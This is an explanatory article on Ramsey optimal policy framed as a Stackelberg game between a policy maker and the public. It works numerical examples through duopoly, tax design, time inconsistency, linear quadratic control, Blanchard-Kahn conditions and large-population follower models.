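# Ramsey optimal policy as a Stackelberg game led by the policy maker

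## The policy maker, the public and who moves first

A Ramsey plan is the best path of policy a government can choose when it commits at the start and the public foresees what it will do. The path might be a tax rate for each coming year or an interest rate for each coming quarter. Economists work out the plan as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. Here the policy maker leads and the private sector (households and firms) follows. The leader chooses knowing how the follower will respond.

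The names Ramsey and Stackelberg come from work that predates the study of governments whose future decisions the public tries to guess, which began in the 1970s. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published his article on taxation in 1927, and Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, published his book on markets with few sellers in 1934. In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) credit two engineers, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, with first showing in 1973 that the leader in a game played over time will later want to change its plan. They count the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott among those who followed, for their 1980 article on optimal taxation. Since that article, according to *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* (2020), economists have also called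 the leader's solution "Ramsey optimal policy".

### Two firms

The players in von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011) are firms. He revisited a problem from Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 work, which was how much two firms will produce when each one's sales lower the price for both.

Suppose the price of a good equals 12 minus the total quantity that the two firms bring to market, and production costs nothing. A follower that sees the leader produce $q_L$ earns $(12 - q_L - q_F)\,q_F$, which is largest at

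$$q_F = \frac{12 - q_L}{2}.$$

This formula is the follower's reaction function. If the two firms choose simultaneously and each responds correctly to the other, both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm instead chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader can substitute the reaction function into its own profit, which becomes $(12 - q_L)\,q_L/2$ and is largest at $q_L = 6$. The follower responds with 3, the price drops to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

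The leader gains only because it cannot reverse its move. Once the follower has fixed its output at 3, the leader would do better to cut its own from 6 to 4.5, raising the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. But a follower that expected the cut would not have chosen 3, and the two firms would return to 4 each. Von der Fehr (2010), in *Leader, Or Just Dominant?*, makes this point about the textbook model of one dominant firm among many small ones: the small firms' decisions are best responses, but the dominant firm's decision is no longer optimal once the small firms have made theirs. He thinks economists should assume a leader only where decisions are irreversible and one party does move first, which he considers rare. The objection also applies to governments, since a parliament can change a tax rate at any time.

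Stackelberg did not expect the arrangement to last. Wako and Ohta report in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* that he thought the follower would eventually try to take the lead because it earned less. If both firms in the example produce the leader's quantity, total output is 12 and the price is zero.

That struggle does not arise between a government and its public, because no single household is big enough to lead. Von der Fehr's article contains the relevant mathematics for firms. In his model, one large firm chooses first, and $N$ small firms see its choice and then choose simultaneously. As $N$ grows without limit, the small firms come to behave as if they could not affect the price. Households are in roughly the same position with tax policy, since each responds to the tax rate without expecting its own response to change it.

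### Ramsey's question

Stiglitz (2015) recounts in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* that Ramsey got his question from the economist A. C. Pigou. If a government must raise a given amount of revenue by taxing goods, which set of taxes would reduce welfare least? Taxes on goods distort what people buy, because people buy less of a taxed good even when they value it at more than it costs to make.

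Ramsey concluded that taxes should reduce the consumption of every good in the same proportion (measured along a demand curve that leaves out the effect of being poorer). In the simplest case, the demand for each good depends only on its own price and sellers will supply any amount at a constant cost. The tax rate on a good should then be inversely proportional to its elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5 for salt and 2 for restaurant meals, a tax of 8% on salt and 2% on meals lowers the consumption of each by 4%.

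Ramsey proved the rule for small amounts of revenue and for quadratic utility functions. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that it also holds at the margin when the revenue is large. But Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that it fails when the government cannot tax some goods freely and the prices of those goods affect demand for the others.

The question only makes sense if the government cannot use a lump-sum tax, a fixed sum per person that nobody can reduce by behaving differently, because such a tax would raise the money without distortion. Stiglitz points out that this restriction is hard to justify under Ramsey's own assumption that everyone is identical, since nothing would then prevent a lump-sum tax. Real governments avoid it because an equal charge per person falls hardest on the poor, but Ramsey's rule is also hard on the poor because it puts the highest rates on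 goods people can't easily give up. Modern Ramsey models usually just assume that lump-sum taxes are unavailable.

The government in Ramsey's problem is already a leader in Stackelberg's sense. It sets taxes first, and households then adjust what they buy. Their demand curves are the reaction function that the government has to take into account when it chooses the taxes.

### A tax model without dates

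Kydland and Prescott circulated a version of their 1980 article in 1979 as *Dynamic Optimal Taxation, Rational Expectations and Control Theory*. The article is about taxation over time, but the government's position as leader is easier to see first in a static tax problem, with labour in place of Ramsey's many goods.

In its barest form the problem runs as follows. A household works an amount $n$ at a wage of 1, pays a share $\tau$ of its earnings in tax and consumes the rest, so that $c = (1-\tau)n$. It takes the tax rate as given and chooses consumption and labour to maximise its utility $U(c,n)$. At the best choice a little more work brings in exactly as much satisfaction as it costs:

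$$(1-\tau)\,U_c + U_n = 0,$$

where $U_c$ is the gain from a little more consumption and $U_n$, a negative number, is the effect of a little more work. This is the household's first-order condition.

The government has to raise an amount $g$, so its budget requires $\tau n = g$. It chooses $\tau$ to maximise the household's utility $U(c,n)$, but it can't choose $c$ and $n$ directly. They must satisfy both budgets and the household's first-order condition, which has the same role here as $(12-q_L)/2$ had for the two firms. So the government faces a leader's problem, even though it and the household have the same objective.

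For example, let utility be $U = c - n^2/2$. The first-order condition is then $n = 1-\tau$, so people work less as the tax rate rises. Suppose the government needs revenue of 0.16. If it expected people to keep working as they do untaxed ($n = 1$), it would set a rate of 16%, but labour would fall to 0.84 and the tax would raise only about 0.134. A government that knows the response solves $\tau(1-\tau) = 0.16$ instead. The solutions are 20% and 80%, and it picks 20% because that leaves the household with utility of 0.32 rather than 0.02. A lump-sum tax of 0.16 would have left 0.34, so the distortion lowers utility by 0.02. Near the 20% rate, each further unit of revenue lowers the household's utility by about 1.33 units. This number is a shadow price, or multiplier, which is the marginal value to the optimiser of relaxing a constraint, in this case the government's need for revenue.

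The same example shows how much the outcome depends on who moves first. Suppose the government now chooses its spending as well, and the public values each unit of spending at 4/3 units of private consumption. If the government leads, it still sets a rate of 20%, because at that rate the last unit of revenue reduces private welfare by as much as the spending it funds is worth. Total welfare is about 0.53. If people have instead already done their work when the government sets the rate, the tax can no longer discourage them. Each unit moved from private consumption to public spending then adds a third of a unit to welfare, so the government takes everything. Households that expect this do not work at all, because they would keep nothing and no single household's effort would noticeably change public spending. Welfare is then zero, although the government is just as benevolent as before and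 the households have the same tastes. QuantEcon's *Ramsey Plans, Time Inconsistency, Sustainable Plans*, a lecture in an open online series on computational economics, calls the arrangement of who chooses when a "timing protocol", and one of its themes is how such protocols affect outcomes.

### What dates change

In the static model the household responds to one number, which is already set. In a model with many dates, a household deciding how much to save this year responds to the tax on capital income next year and the year after. QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans* sets out the timing with a multi-period version of the two-firm game. Changing output is costly, so each firm cares about what its rival will produce later. At date 0 the leader chooses its output for every future date, once and for all. The follower sees the whole sequence and then, still at date 0, chooses its own. Its reaction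 function therefore maps one infinite sequence to another.

To compare sequences, the policy maker needs a single score, which in most of this literature is a loss function. It is a weighted sum of the squares of things the policy maker dislikes, such as the distance of inflation from its target. In *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Ramsey Optimal Policy with Exogenous Forcing Variables* (2017), the policy maker's preferences consist only of those weights. The policy maker multiplies the loss at date $t$ by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so later losses count for less. With $\beta = 0.99$ per quarter, a loss ten years away counts for about two thirds as much as the same loss today.

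A model of the follower must specify how people foresee policy, and it usually assumes rational expectations. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, write this assumption as an equation in which the inflation rate people expect equals the mathematical expectation of the actual rate. People will often still be wrong, but not in a systematic direction that they could have noticed and corrected. Kydland and Prescott conceded that it was still open to debate whether real forecasts meet this standard, but their argument requires only that the public can partly predict policy, for example by expecting lower tax rates in recessions.

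Expectations also divide the variables in a model into two kinds. A predetermined variable, such as the stock of machines and buildings, has a current value inherited from the past. A jump variable can change at once because it depends on what people expect. Inflation is a jump variable in many models. If firms learn today that the central bank will be lenient next year, they may raise their prices today. The policy maker does not set a jump variable, but its plan determines how the variable moves, and as the leader it takes this into account when choosing the plan.

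Under commitment, the policy maker chooses a plan once, at date 0, and keeps to it at every later date. The plan can still respond to events, for example by specifying in advance how much the interest rate will rise if oil prices rise by a given amount. Under discretion, the policy maker chooses afresh each period and takes the public's expectations of later policy as given. These terms have caused some confusion because an older debate used them differently. Chatelain and Ralf note that Milton Friedman in 1948 used "discretion" to mean any policy that adjusts its instruments when the economy strays from its targets, and by that definition many committed plans would be discretionary.

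Timing makes the leader's problem hard because the government can be both first and second mover in the reversed example, depending on the date. When it announces next year's tax on capital income, it moves first, since people have yet to save. By next year the capital already exists, and a government that chose again would move second. Economists call this time inconsistency. In the abstract of their 1979 version, Kydland and Prescott write that there is "little hope of the optimal plan being implemented" for this reason, and that standard control theory cannot be used to find the plan either.

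If a system does not anticipate policy, the planner steering it is playing what Kydland and Prescott call a game against nature, and can choose the best action at each date from the system's current state. A government leading people who do anticipate policy has to choose its whole path at once, because what people expect it to do later affects what they do now.

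## Controlling a system that does not anticipate: the single-agent problem

The standard tool for a game against nature is the linear quadratic regulator, which steers a linear system so as to minimize a quadratic loss. Economists adopted it from engineering in the 1960s. Chatelain and Ralf recall a dispute in the 1970s over how to use the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, which had hundreds of equations. The model's users compiled a menu of simulations for different paths of the policy instruments, but some economists wanted to calculate a single policy by optimal control instead. The leader's problem in a Ramsey plan has most of the same elements as the regulator problem, so it helps to solve a small regulator problem in full.

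### One reservoir

Suppose an operator controls the water level in a reservoir. Let $y_t$ be the level at date $t$, in metres above its target, and let $u_t$ be the change the operator makes by pumping water in or letting it out. The law of motion is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + u_t.$$

The system is linear because next period's level is a weighted sum of the current level and the instrument. Being off target does harm and moving water costs money, so the operator wants to minimise the sum of $y_t^2 + u_t^2$ over all dates, for now without discounting. Because the terms are squared, a gap of two metres adds four times as much to the sum as a gap of one metre, and several small corrections add less than one large correction of the same total size.

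The level starts one metre too high. If the operator does nothing, the loss is 1 in every period forever. Letting out the whole metre at once gives a loss of 1 for the initial gap and 1 for the correction, or 2 in total. Letting out half the remaining gap each period gives a total loss of about 1.667.

The mathematician Richard Bellman's method finds the best policy without comparing infinite paths. Let $V(y)$ be the smallest loss the operator can achieve from a gap of $y$. It must satisfy the Bellman equation

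$$V(y) = \min_u \{\, y^2 + u^2 + V(y+u) \,\},$$

in which the operator chooses only the current action, on the understanding that all later actions will be the best ones available. With a linear system and a quadratic loss, $V(y)$ takes the form $Py^2$ for some number $P$. The minimum is then where $u + P(y+u) = 0$, which gives

$$u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,y.$$

Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives an equation in $P$ alone, $P = 1 + P/(1+P)$, or $P^2 = P + 1$. This is the Riccati equation for the reservoir. Its roots are 1.618 and −0.618, and since a sum of squares cannot be negative, $P$ is 1.618. The operator's best policy is the feedback rule $u = -0.618y$, which makes the action depend on the current state. The level falls from 1 to 0.382, then to 0.146, and continues towards zero, with a total loss of 1.618.

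Working backwards from a final date gives the same number. In the last period, the operator does nothing and loses $y^2$, so $P = 1$. With two periods left, the formula gives $P = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5$. With three it gives 1.6, with four 1.615, and the sequence converges to 1.618 as the number of periods grows.

When there are several state variables and instruments, $y$ and $u$ become vectors, the law of motion is $y_{t+1} = Ay_t + Bu_t$, and the loss in each period is $y_t^\top R y_t + u_t^\top Q u_t$, where the matrices $R$ and $Q$ hold the weights. QuantEcon's *Lagrangian for LQ Control* derives the feedback rule $u = -Fy$ with

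$$F = (Q + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A,$$

$$P = R + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(Q + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A.$$

Setting all four matrices to 1 gives the reservoir. The matrix Riccati equation also has more than one solution, and the right one is again the positive one, meaning that $y^\top P y$ is positive for every non-zero $y$. Multiplying $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{\beta}$ turns a discounted problem into an undiscounted one, so the same theory applies. With $\beta = 0.5$, $P$ for the reservoir falls to 1.414 and the operator removes only 41% of the gap each period, since later gaps matter less.

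### Solving again a period later

At date 0 the operator plans to change the level by −0.618, then −0.236, then −0.090. Suppose that a new operator takes over at date 1, when the level is 0.382, and solves the problem from scratch. The Riccati equation contains neither the date nor the starting level, so the new operator arrives at the same $P$ and the same rule, and lets out $0.618 \times 0.382 = 0.236$ metres, as the old plan prescribed.

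This is an instance of Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the state the plan has reached. If some other continuation from 0.382 had a lower loss, the original operator could have attached it to the first step of the plan and lowered the total loss. The argument works because the operator's later choices do not affect the initial gap, the first correction or the level at date 1.

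An operator in this position therefore gains nothing from commitment, because choosing once at date 0 produces the same path as choosing again each period.

### Adding rain

Now suppose the reservoir is at its target and the forecast is for one metre of rain by next period and none after that. The operator minimises $u^2 + P(u+1)^2$ by letting out 0.618 metres before the rain arrives. The total loss is 0.618.

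If the forecast is instead an even chance of no rain or two metres, the expected square of next period's level is $(u+1)^2 + 1$. The extra 1 is the variance of the rainfall, which does not depend on $u$, so the operator still lets out 0.618 metres, but the expected loss rises to 2.236.

Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 established this property, certainty equivalence, for linear quadratic problems in general. As QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains, it splits the problem into two separate tasks. The decision maker can work out the best action as if the future were known, and then put the best available forecasts in place of the unknown values. When new shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ arrive every period, the expected loss in a problem with one state variable is

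$$Py^2 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,P\sigma^2,$$

and only the second term depends on the variance. For the reservoir with $\beta = 0.99$ and shocks with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, that term is about 1.6. The shocks then cost roughly as much as starting a full metre off target, yet the operator removes 61.5% of the gap each period with or without them.

The result depends on the quadratic loss. If a flood did disproportionately more harm than an equally large shortfall, a careful operator would release more water when facing the even chance than when a metre was certain to come.

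### The same solution from shadow prices

The operator can also treat the law of motion at each date as a constraint and give it a multiplier, $2\mu_{t+1}$ (the 2 keeps the formulas tidy). Without rain, the conditions for a minimum are

$$u_t = -\mu_{t+1}, \qquad \mu_t = y_t + \mu_{t+1}.$$

$\mu_t$ is the shadow price of the level, and $2\mu_t$ is the loss from one more unit of water at date $t$. The operator satisfies the condition on $u_t$ by releasing water until the loss from releasing a little more equals the later loss it would prevent. The other condition splits the loss from extra water at date $t$ into the loss in that period and the loss from starting the next period with more water.

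Combining these conditions with the law of motion gives two equations that carry the level and its price forward:

$$y_{t+1} = 2y_t - \mu_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - y_t.$$

The past fixes the starting level at 1 but does not fix $\mu_0$, and every choice of $\mu_0$ gives a path that satisfies the equations at all dates. Three choices of $\mu_0$ lead to very different water levels.

| $\mu_0$ | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 | Date 6 |
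|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.600 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 2.600 |
| 1.618 | 1 | 0.382 | 0.146 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 1.640 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.080 | −0.120 | −0.440 | −1.200 | −3.160 |

The terminal condition requires the level to approach zero, because otherwise the loss would be infinite. Only $\mu_0 = 1.618$ satisfies this condition. The level is therefore a predetermined variable, while its shadow price is a jump variable. If a storm suddenly raised the level to 2, the shadow price would immediately jump to 3.236.

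This selection depends on the roots, or eigenvalues, of the pair of equations. Every path is the sum of two components, one multiplied by 0.382 each period and the other by 2.618. The terminal condition rules out the growing component, so the shadow price must be 1.618 times the level. That ratio is $P$, the solution of the Riccati equation. *A nonrecursive algebraic solution for the discrete Riccati equation* (Vaughan, 1970) showed how to find the solution directly in this way, without working backwards from a distant final date. In a small example timed by QuantEcon, a direct method took about 0.1 milliseconds and iteration took 1.8 milliseconds.

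The two roots multiply to 1 because the roots of any undiscounted regulator come in reciprocal pairs. Unless some roots have a size of exactly 1, half of them are therefore stable (smaller than 1 in size) and half are unstable. Each state variable has one shadow price whose starting value is unknown, so there are as many unstable roots as unknown starting values. The terminal condition supplies just enough restrictions to determine these values.

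### Counting roots when nobody is optimising

Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn carried this reasoning over in 1980 to linear models that need not come from anyone's optimisation. Such a model has some predetermined variables, with known starting values, and some jump variables. Blanchard and Kahn assumed that expectations do not grow exponentially, and then counted roots. *Job insecurity and equilibrium determinacy in a rational expectations, New Keynesian model* (2025) gives their conditions in terms of the stable ones:

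- If there are as many stable roots as predetermined variables, the model has exactly one solution. Economists call this determinacy.
- If there are more stable roots than predetermined variables, it has infinitely many.
- If there are fewer, it has none.

For example, suppose the money supply is predetermined and closes a tenth of its distance from normal each period. The price level is a jump variable, halfway between today's money supply and the price level people expect tomorrow. With both measured as deviations from normal, the equations are

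$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t, \qquad p_t = 0.5\,m_t + 0.5\,p_{t+1}.$$

The roots are 0.9 and 2, so there is one stable root for the one predetermined variable. QuantEcon solves a system with these numbers by the same routine it uses for the regulator, and in the solution the price level must be 0.909 times the money supply. If the money supply is 1 and the price level also starts at 1, prices must follow the path 1, 1, 1.1, 1.39, 2.05 and upwards while the money supply shrinks. They rise only because people expect them to rise further, and the ban on exponential growth rules out such bubbles.

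Changing the numbers produces the other cases. If the money supply grew by 10% a period instead, both roots would exceed 1 and no starting price level could keep the system bounded. If the weights on money and on tomorrow's price level were −1 and 2, the roots would be 0.9 and 0.5. Prices would then return to normal from any starting level, so the model could not determine the starting level.

The count also depends on how the economist classifies the variables. If contracts fixed the initial price level in the example, there would be two predetermined variables, still only one stable root, and in general no solution. *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* objects that Blanchard and Kahn offer no economic or mathematical criterion for the classification, which matters a great deal when economists judge simple interest-rate rules. (Readers who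 look up the propositions there should know that the inequality signs in two of them are reversed.)

The article also notes a difference in the terminal condition. For the reservoir operator, the condition follows from minimising the loss, since a diverging path is a bad policy. In a model without an optimiser, stability is an extra assumption. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (2026) therefore treats the Blanchard–Kahn conditions as a rule for selecting one path from the larger set that satisfies the model's equations. (DSGE, for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, is the main family of models in modern macroeconomics.) Blanchard and Kahn noted that when the equations are the optimality conditions of a linear quadratic problem, the number of unstable eigenvalues always equals the number of non-predetermined variables, as their conditions require.

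### Nature as the other player

Game theorists were using the phrase "game against nature" by 1951, when Milnor studied the criteria a player might use in such games in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Nature is a player in name only. Rain can surprise the operator, but it has no aims and does not depend on the operator's strategy. Kydland and Prescott brought the phrase into the debate on policy in 1977, when they argued that policy makers are playing against "rational economic agents" instead. They also noted that a player against nature never needs to randomise, whereas a policy maker facing people who anticipate sometimes does better with a partly random policy.

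Uncertainty is therefore not what separates the two kinds of game. In QuantEcon's formal version, the environment follows

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, \varepsilon_{t+1}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is a random shock. Wet months can follow wet months, and the shocks can be as large as one likes. But the decision maker's actions do not appear in the equation, and $f$ stays the same whatever rule the decision maker adopts.

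A system that includes people can also meet the requirements of ordinary control. Kydland and Prescott accepted that control theory would be the right tool if people formed their expectations of inflation mechanically from past prices. Suppose that each year people move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the inflation they have just seen. Their forecast is then one more predetermined variable, and the policy maker can add it to the vector $y$ and solve the regulator as before. This year's policy affects next year's forecast, but no forecast depends on future policy. Kydland and Prescott doubted that real people behave this way. They argued that expectations change immediately when a new government that cares less about inflation takes office, even though past prices have not changed.

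The reservoir would pose the same difficulty if farmers drew more water from it this month whenever they expected the operator to hold water back next month. The level at date 1 would then depend on what the operator was going to do at date 2. Changing the later steps of the plan would also change the first period, so the proof of Bellman's principle, which requires the first period to stay the same, would fail.

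## How the public responds to an announced plan

A firm that expects a tax on its capital is in the same position as those farmers, because what it does this year depends on policy in later years.

### One firm and a path of tax rates

Suppose a small firm holds capital $k_t$ at date $t$. Each unit produces one unit of output, of which the government takes a share $\tau_t$, and holding $k_t$ units costs $k_t^2/2$ in upkeep. If the firm could adjust freely it would hold $1-\tau_t$, the point at which the last unit earns after tax exactly what it costs. But changing its capital by $v$ costs another $v^2/2$. Leaving out discounting, as with the reservoir, the firm minimises the sum over all dates of

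$$\tfrac12\,[k_t-(1-\tau_t)]^2+\tfrac12\,(k_{t+1}-k_t)^2.$$

This is the reservoir problem with a target that the government moves. The firm takes the entire path of tax rates as given, since nothing one small firm does will change them. Its best choice of $k_{t+1}$ satisfies

$$k_{t+1}-k_t=\big[(1-\tau_{t+1})-k_{t+1}\big]+\big[k_{t+2}-k_{t+1}\big].$$

This condition is an Euler equation, which links an agent's choice today to its choice in the next period. The left side is the cost of adding the last unit now. The right side is what that unit earns next period, net of upkeep, plus the cost the firm saves by not adding it then. Investment today therefore depends on next period's tax and investment, and next period's investment depends on the tax in the period after that.

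The roots of this equation are 0.382 and 2.618, the same as for the reservoir. Ruling out the growing component leaves

$$k_{t+1}=0.382\,k_t+0.382\,(1-\tau_{t+1})+0.146\,(1-\tau_{t+2})+0.056\,(1-\tau_{t+3})+\dots,$$

where each weight on a future tax rate is 0.382 times the one before. QuantEcon solves the follower's problem in its two-firm game by the same method and describes the solution as "feedback-feedforward". The first term carries the past forward and the others bring the future back.

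Suppose the tax has been 10% for a long time, so the firm holds capital of 0.9. At date 0 the government announces a 40% rate for date 3 only. The firm's capital then falls to 0.883, 0.850 and 0.766 at dates 1, 2 and 3, and recovers to 0.849 and 0.880 at dates 4 and 5. The 40% rate raises about 0.31. If it had been a complete surprise, it would have applied to capital of 0.9 and raised 0.36.

Changing the tax rate at one date changes capital at both earlier and later dates. For any sequence of tax rates, the Euler equations, the initial capital stock and the condition that rules out the growing component determine the sequence of capital stocks. These conditions are the leader's constraint, so the government can choose any pair of tax and capital sequences that satisfies them, but no other. If the firm is uncertain about future taxes, certainty equivalence applies and it puts its forecasts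 into the same formula.

The leader could substitute the firm's formula into its own objective, but then its payoff at each date would depend on every later tax rate. QuantEcon calls the resulting problem "unpleasant" and instead keeps the Euler equations as separate constraints, one for each date. The firm still makes its own first move, but the leader appears to choose it in this formulation because the leader determines it by choosing the tax path to which the firm responds.

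### Taxing savings and work

A two-period tax problem is enough to show how this constraint affects a government. It is a simplified variant of a model that Stanley Fischer published in 1980 and that Chari and Kehoe (1990) later adapted in *Sustainable Plans*.

In the first period each household saves $k$, at a cost of $k^2/2$. In the second it works $n$, at a cost of $n^2/2$. Saving and work each return one unit of output per unit. The government needs 0.18 per household in the second period and can tax savings at a rate $\tau_k$ and earnings at a rate $\tau_n$. Households consume what is left, and welfare is their consumption minus the two costs. Their best responses are

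$$k=1-\tau_k,\qquad n=1-\tau_n.$$

A government that commits to both rates before anyone saves takes these responses into account, so its budget requires $\tau_k(1-\tau_k)+\tau_n(1-\tau_n)=0.18$. Each tax lowers welfare by the revenue it collects plus half the square of its rate, so setting the two rates equal is best. Both taxes are 10%, households save 0.9 and work 0.9, and welfare is 0.81. A lump-sum tax would have given 0.82.

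Suppose the government may choose again in the second period, after households have saved 0.9. A tax on savings can no longer discourage saving, so the government raises all its revenue by taxing savings at 20% and stops taxing work. Households work more, and welfare is 0.815. Households would vote for this change, since the government's only aim is their welfare.

If households expect this, they save $1-\tau_k$, where $\tau_k$ is the later tax rate, and the government must raise $\tau_k(1-\tau_k)=0.18$ from savings alone. The rate is 23.5%, saving drops to 0.765 and welfare is 0.792. Everyone would have preferred the plan with two taxes of 10%. Kydland and Prescott's 1980 model has the same conflict over an infinite horizon.

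| Case | Tax on savings | Tax on work | Saving | Work | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum tax | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.820 |
| Commitment | 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| Surprise after saving | 20% | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.815 |
| Foreseen later choice | 23.5% | 0 | 0.765 | 1 | 0.792 |
| Foreseen, low saving | 76.5% | 0 | 0.235 | 1 | 0.528 |
| Foreseen, no saving | 100% | 23.5% | 0 | 0.765 | 0.292 |

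The last two rows are also equilibria when the government chooses late. The tax rate it will need depends on average savings, $K$. A household that expects a tax of $0.18/K$ saves $1-0.18/K$, which equals $K$ when $K$ is 0.765 or 0.235. Low saving can therefore be self-fulfilling, because people who expect others to save little expect a high tax and save little themselves. If they expect the government to take all savings, nobody saves, and the government must raise all its revenue by taxing work. In Chari and Kehoe's version, the government needs so much revenue relative to what people can save that, without commitment, saving nothing is the only outcome for any finite number of periods.

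Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, show that a government can eliminate such bad equilibria even if it would lose very little by breaking its word. It promises to tax savings slightly less than it would later like to. In the example, it could promise that if average saving turns out to be 0.235, it will tax savings at 76% rather than 76.5% and make up the lost revenue with a tax of about 0.1% on work. Each household would then want to save 0.24, so 0.235 is no longer self-confirming. The equilibrium with no saving is even easier to eliminate. When nobody saves, a tax on savings raises nothing at any rate, so the government loses nothing by promising 90% instead of 100%, and at 90% each household would want to save something. Barthélemy and Mengus warn that the result depends on people and governments being able to adjust by small amounts,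 and may fail when information is imperfect or the game repeats.

### Why millions of households count as one follower

Each household in these calculations ignored its own effect on the tax rate. To see how much this matters, suppose there are $N$ identical households, the government sets the tax on savings after they have saved, and it still needs 0.18 per household. If one household saves a little more, the rate falls slightly for everyone, but the household itself receives only one $N$th of that benefit. In the best symmetric equilibrium it saves

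$$k=1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\frac{0.18}{k}.$$

| Households | Saving | Tax on savings | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 20% | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.797 | 22.6% | 0.799 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 23.4% | 0.793 |
| Unlimited | 0.765 | 23.5% | 0.792 |

A single household knows that it will pay 0.18 in total whatever it saves, so the tax is a lump sum and the government's freedom to choose late does no harm. If the public could act as one person, there would be no commitment problem in this example. With 100 households, almost all of that advantage is gone.

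Most macroeconomic models use the case in the last row, a continuum of agents, each too small to affect any total. Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, explains that this greatly simplifies the follower's side because nobody can detect what one household does, so the household treats policy as independent of its own actions. It needs to know which taxes it will face, but not how the government would have responded to different behaviour. It also cannot respond strategically, since one household can neither reward nor punish the government.

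Large numbers alone do not always justify this assumption. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines the paradox that, in games played over time, the equilibria with finitely many agents can differ radically from those with a continuum. Much depends on what people can observe. Chari and Kehoe show that if households could see each other's choices, and were patient enough, they could sustain the outcome of a lump-sum tax even though each is negligible. Each household would save fully and work the corresponding amount as long as all the others had done so. After a single deviation, they would all switch to the worst equilibrium, so one household's choice would matter a great deal even though its savings have no effect on the total.

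Levine and Pesendorfer found that the paradox disappears if people observe actions with some error and the total error does not shrink too fast as the population grows. But a tax authority sees individual returns, so households are not anonymous to it. In *When are nonanonymous players negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) study a large player who can tell many small players apart. If the large player observes their actions with error, and the number of actions it controls stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria again approach those of a game with a continuum of small players.

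These conditions seem reasonable for households deciding how much to save. They seem much less reasonable for a national trade union negotiating wages, or for a handful of banks that expect the government to rescue them. A union that sets wages for half the workforce knows that the central bank will react to its decisions, so an economist would have to model it as a second strategic player.

### When an expectations model is a Stackelberg game

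Unlike the firm's equations, those of a Blanchard–Kahn model need not be derived from any agent's optimisation. In *Dynamic Games and Rational-Expectations Models of Macroeconomic Policies*, Dockner and Neck give conditions under which choosing the best policy in such a model is the same as solving the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game.

The game has two players, the government and the private sector, with linear laws of motion and quadratic losses in continuous time. It is open-loop, so each player chooses a complete time path at the start. The private sector takes the path of the government's instrument as given and minimises its own loss. Its best action at each moment is a linear function of the state of the economy, the current instrument and the shadow price that the private sector attaches to the state. Future policy affects the action only through this shadow price. The government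 must therefore include both the state and the shadow price as state variables in its own problem.

In the single-firm example, investment conveys the same information as the shadow price of capital, because the firm invests until the cost of the last unit equals that price. *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* compares investment to inflation, which the policy maker must also include among its state variables.

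A shadow price can jump, as the reservoir's did after the storm. Dockner and Neck therefore match the private sector's shadow prices with the jump variables of the expectations model. Besides some technical assumptions and the usual count of roots, the match requires that:

- the model has as many jump variables as predetermined ones, because every state variable has one shadow price;
- the jump variables are the private sector's shadow prices and obey its terminal condition;
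- the coefficients are those that the private sector's optimisation would produce, which imposes certain symmetries on them;
- the government's instruments are the only outside influence (Dockner and Neck say this could be relaxed);
- the government's loss depends only on the state, the jump variables and its own instruments.

Equal numbers of the two kinds of variable do not guarantee a unique solution. The earlier model of money and prices had one variable of each kind and, with some weights, infinitely many solutions. Uniqueness normally comes from the paired roots of an optimisation problem. Dockner and Neck, however, take equal numbers to imply uniqueness. They therefore consider this the most restrictive condition, since models with rational expectations typically have many solutions.

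Some Stackelberg games, in their usual form, also have unequal numbers of inherited and jump variables. In QuantEcon's two-firm game, the leader inherits two output levels, its own and its rival's, but the only jump variable is the follower's change in output. The follower cannot control the leader's output, so the leader doesn't need to track its marginal value to the follower. Dockner and Neck's conditions are therefore sufficient for the equivalence, but a model that fails them may still pose a leader's problem.

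When the conditions hold, the terminal condition of the expectations model is part of the private sector's optimal plan, so it no longer has to be assumed separately.

Dockner and Neck treat the private sector as one decision maker that takes the government's path as given but accounts for its own effect on the economy. A small household, by contrast, also takes the rest of the economy as given, including prices. *Optimal Social Policies in Mean Field Games* (Nuño, 2017) models a continuum of such agents and one large leader. In a mean field game, each of very many players responds to the distribution of all the others. According to *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity and Anonymity* (2025), the approximation is justified when the players are numerous, alike and anonymous.

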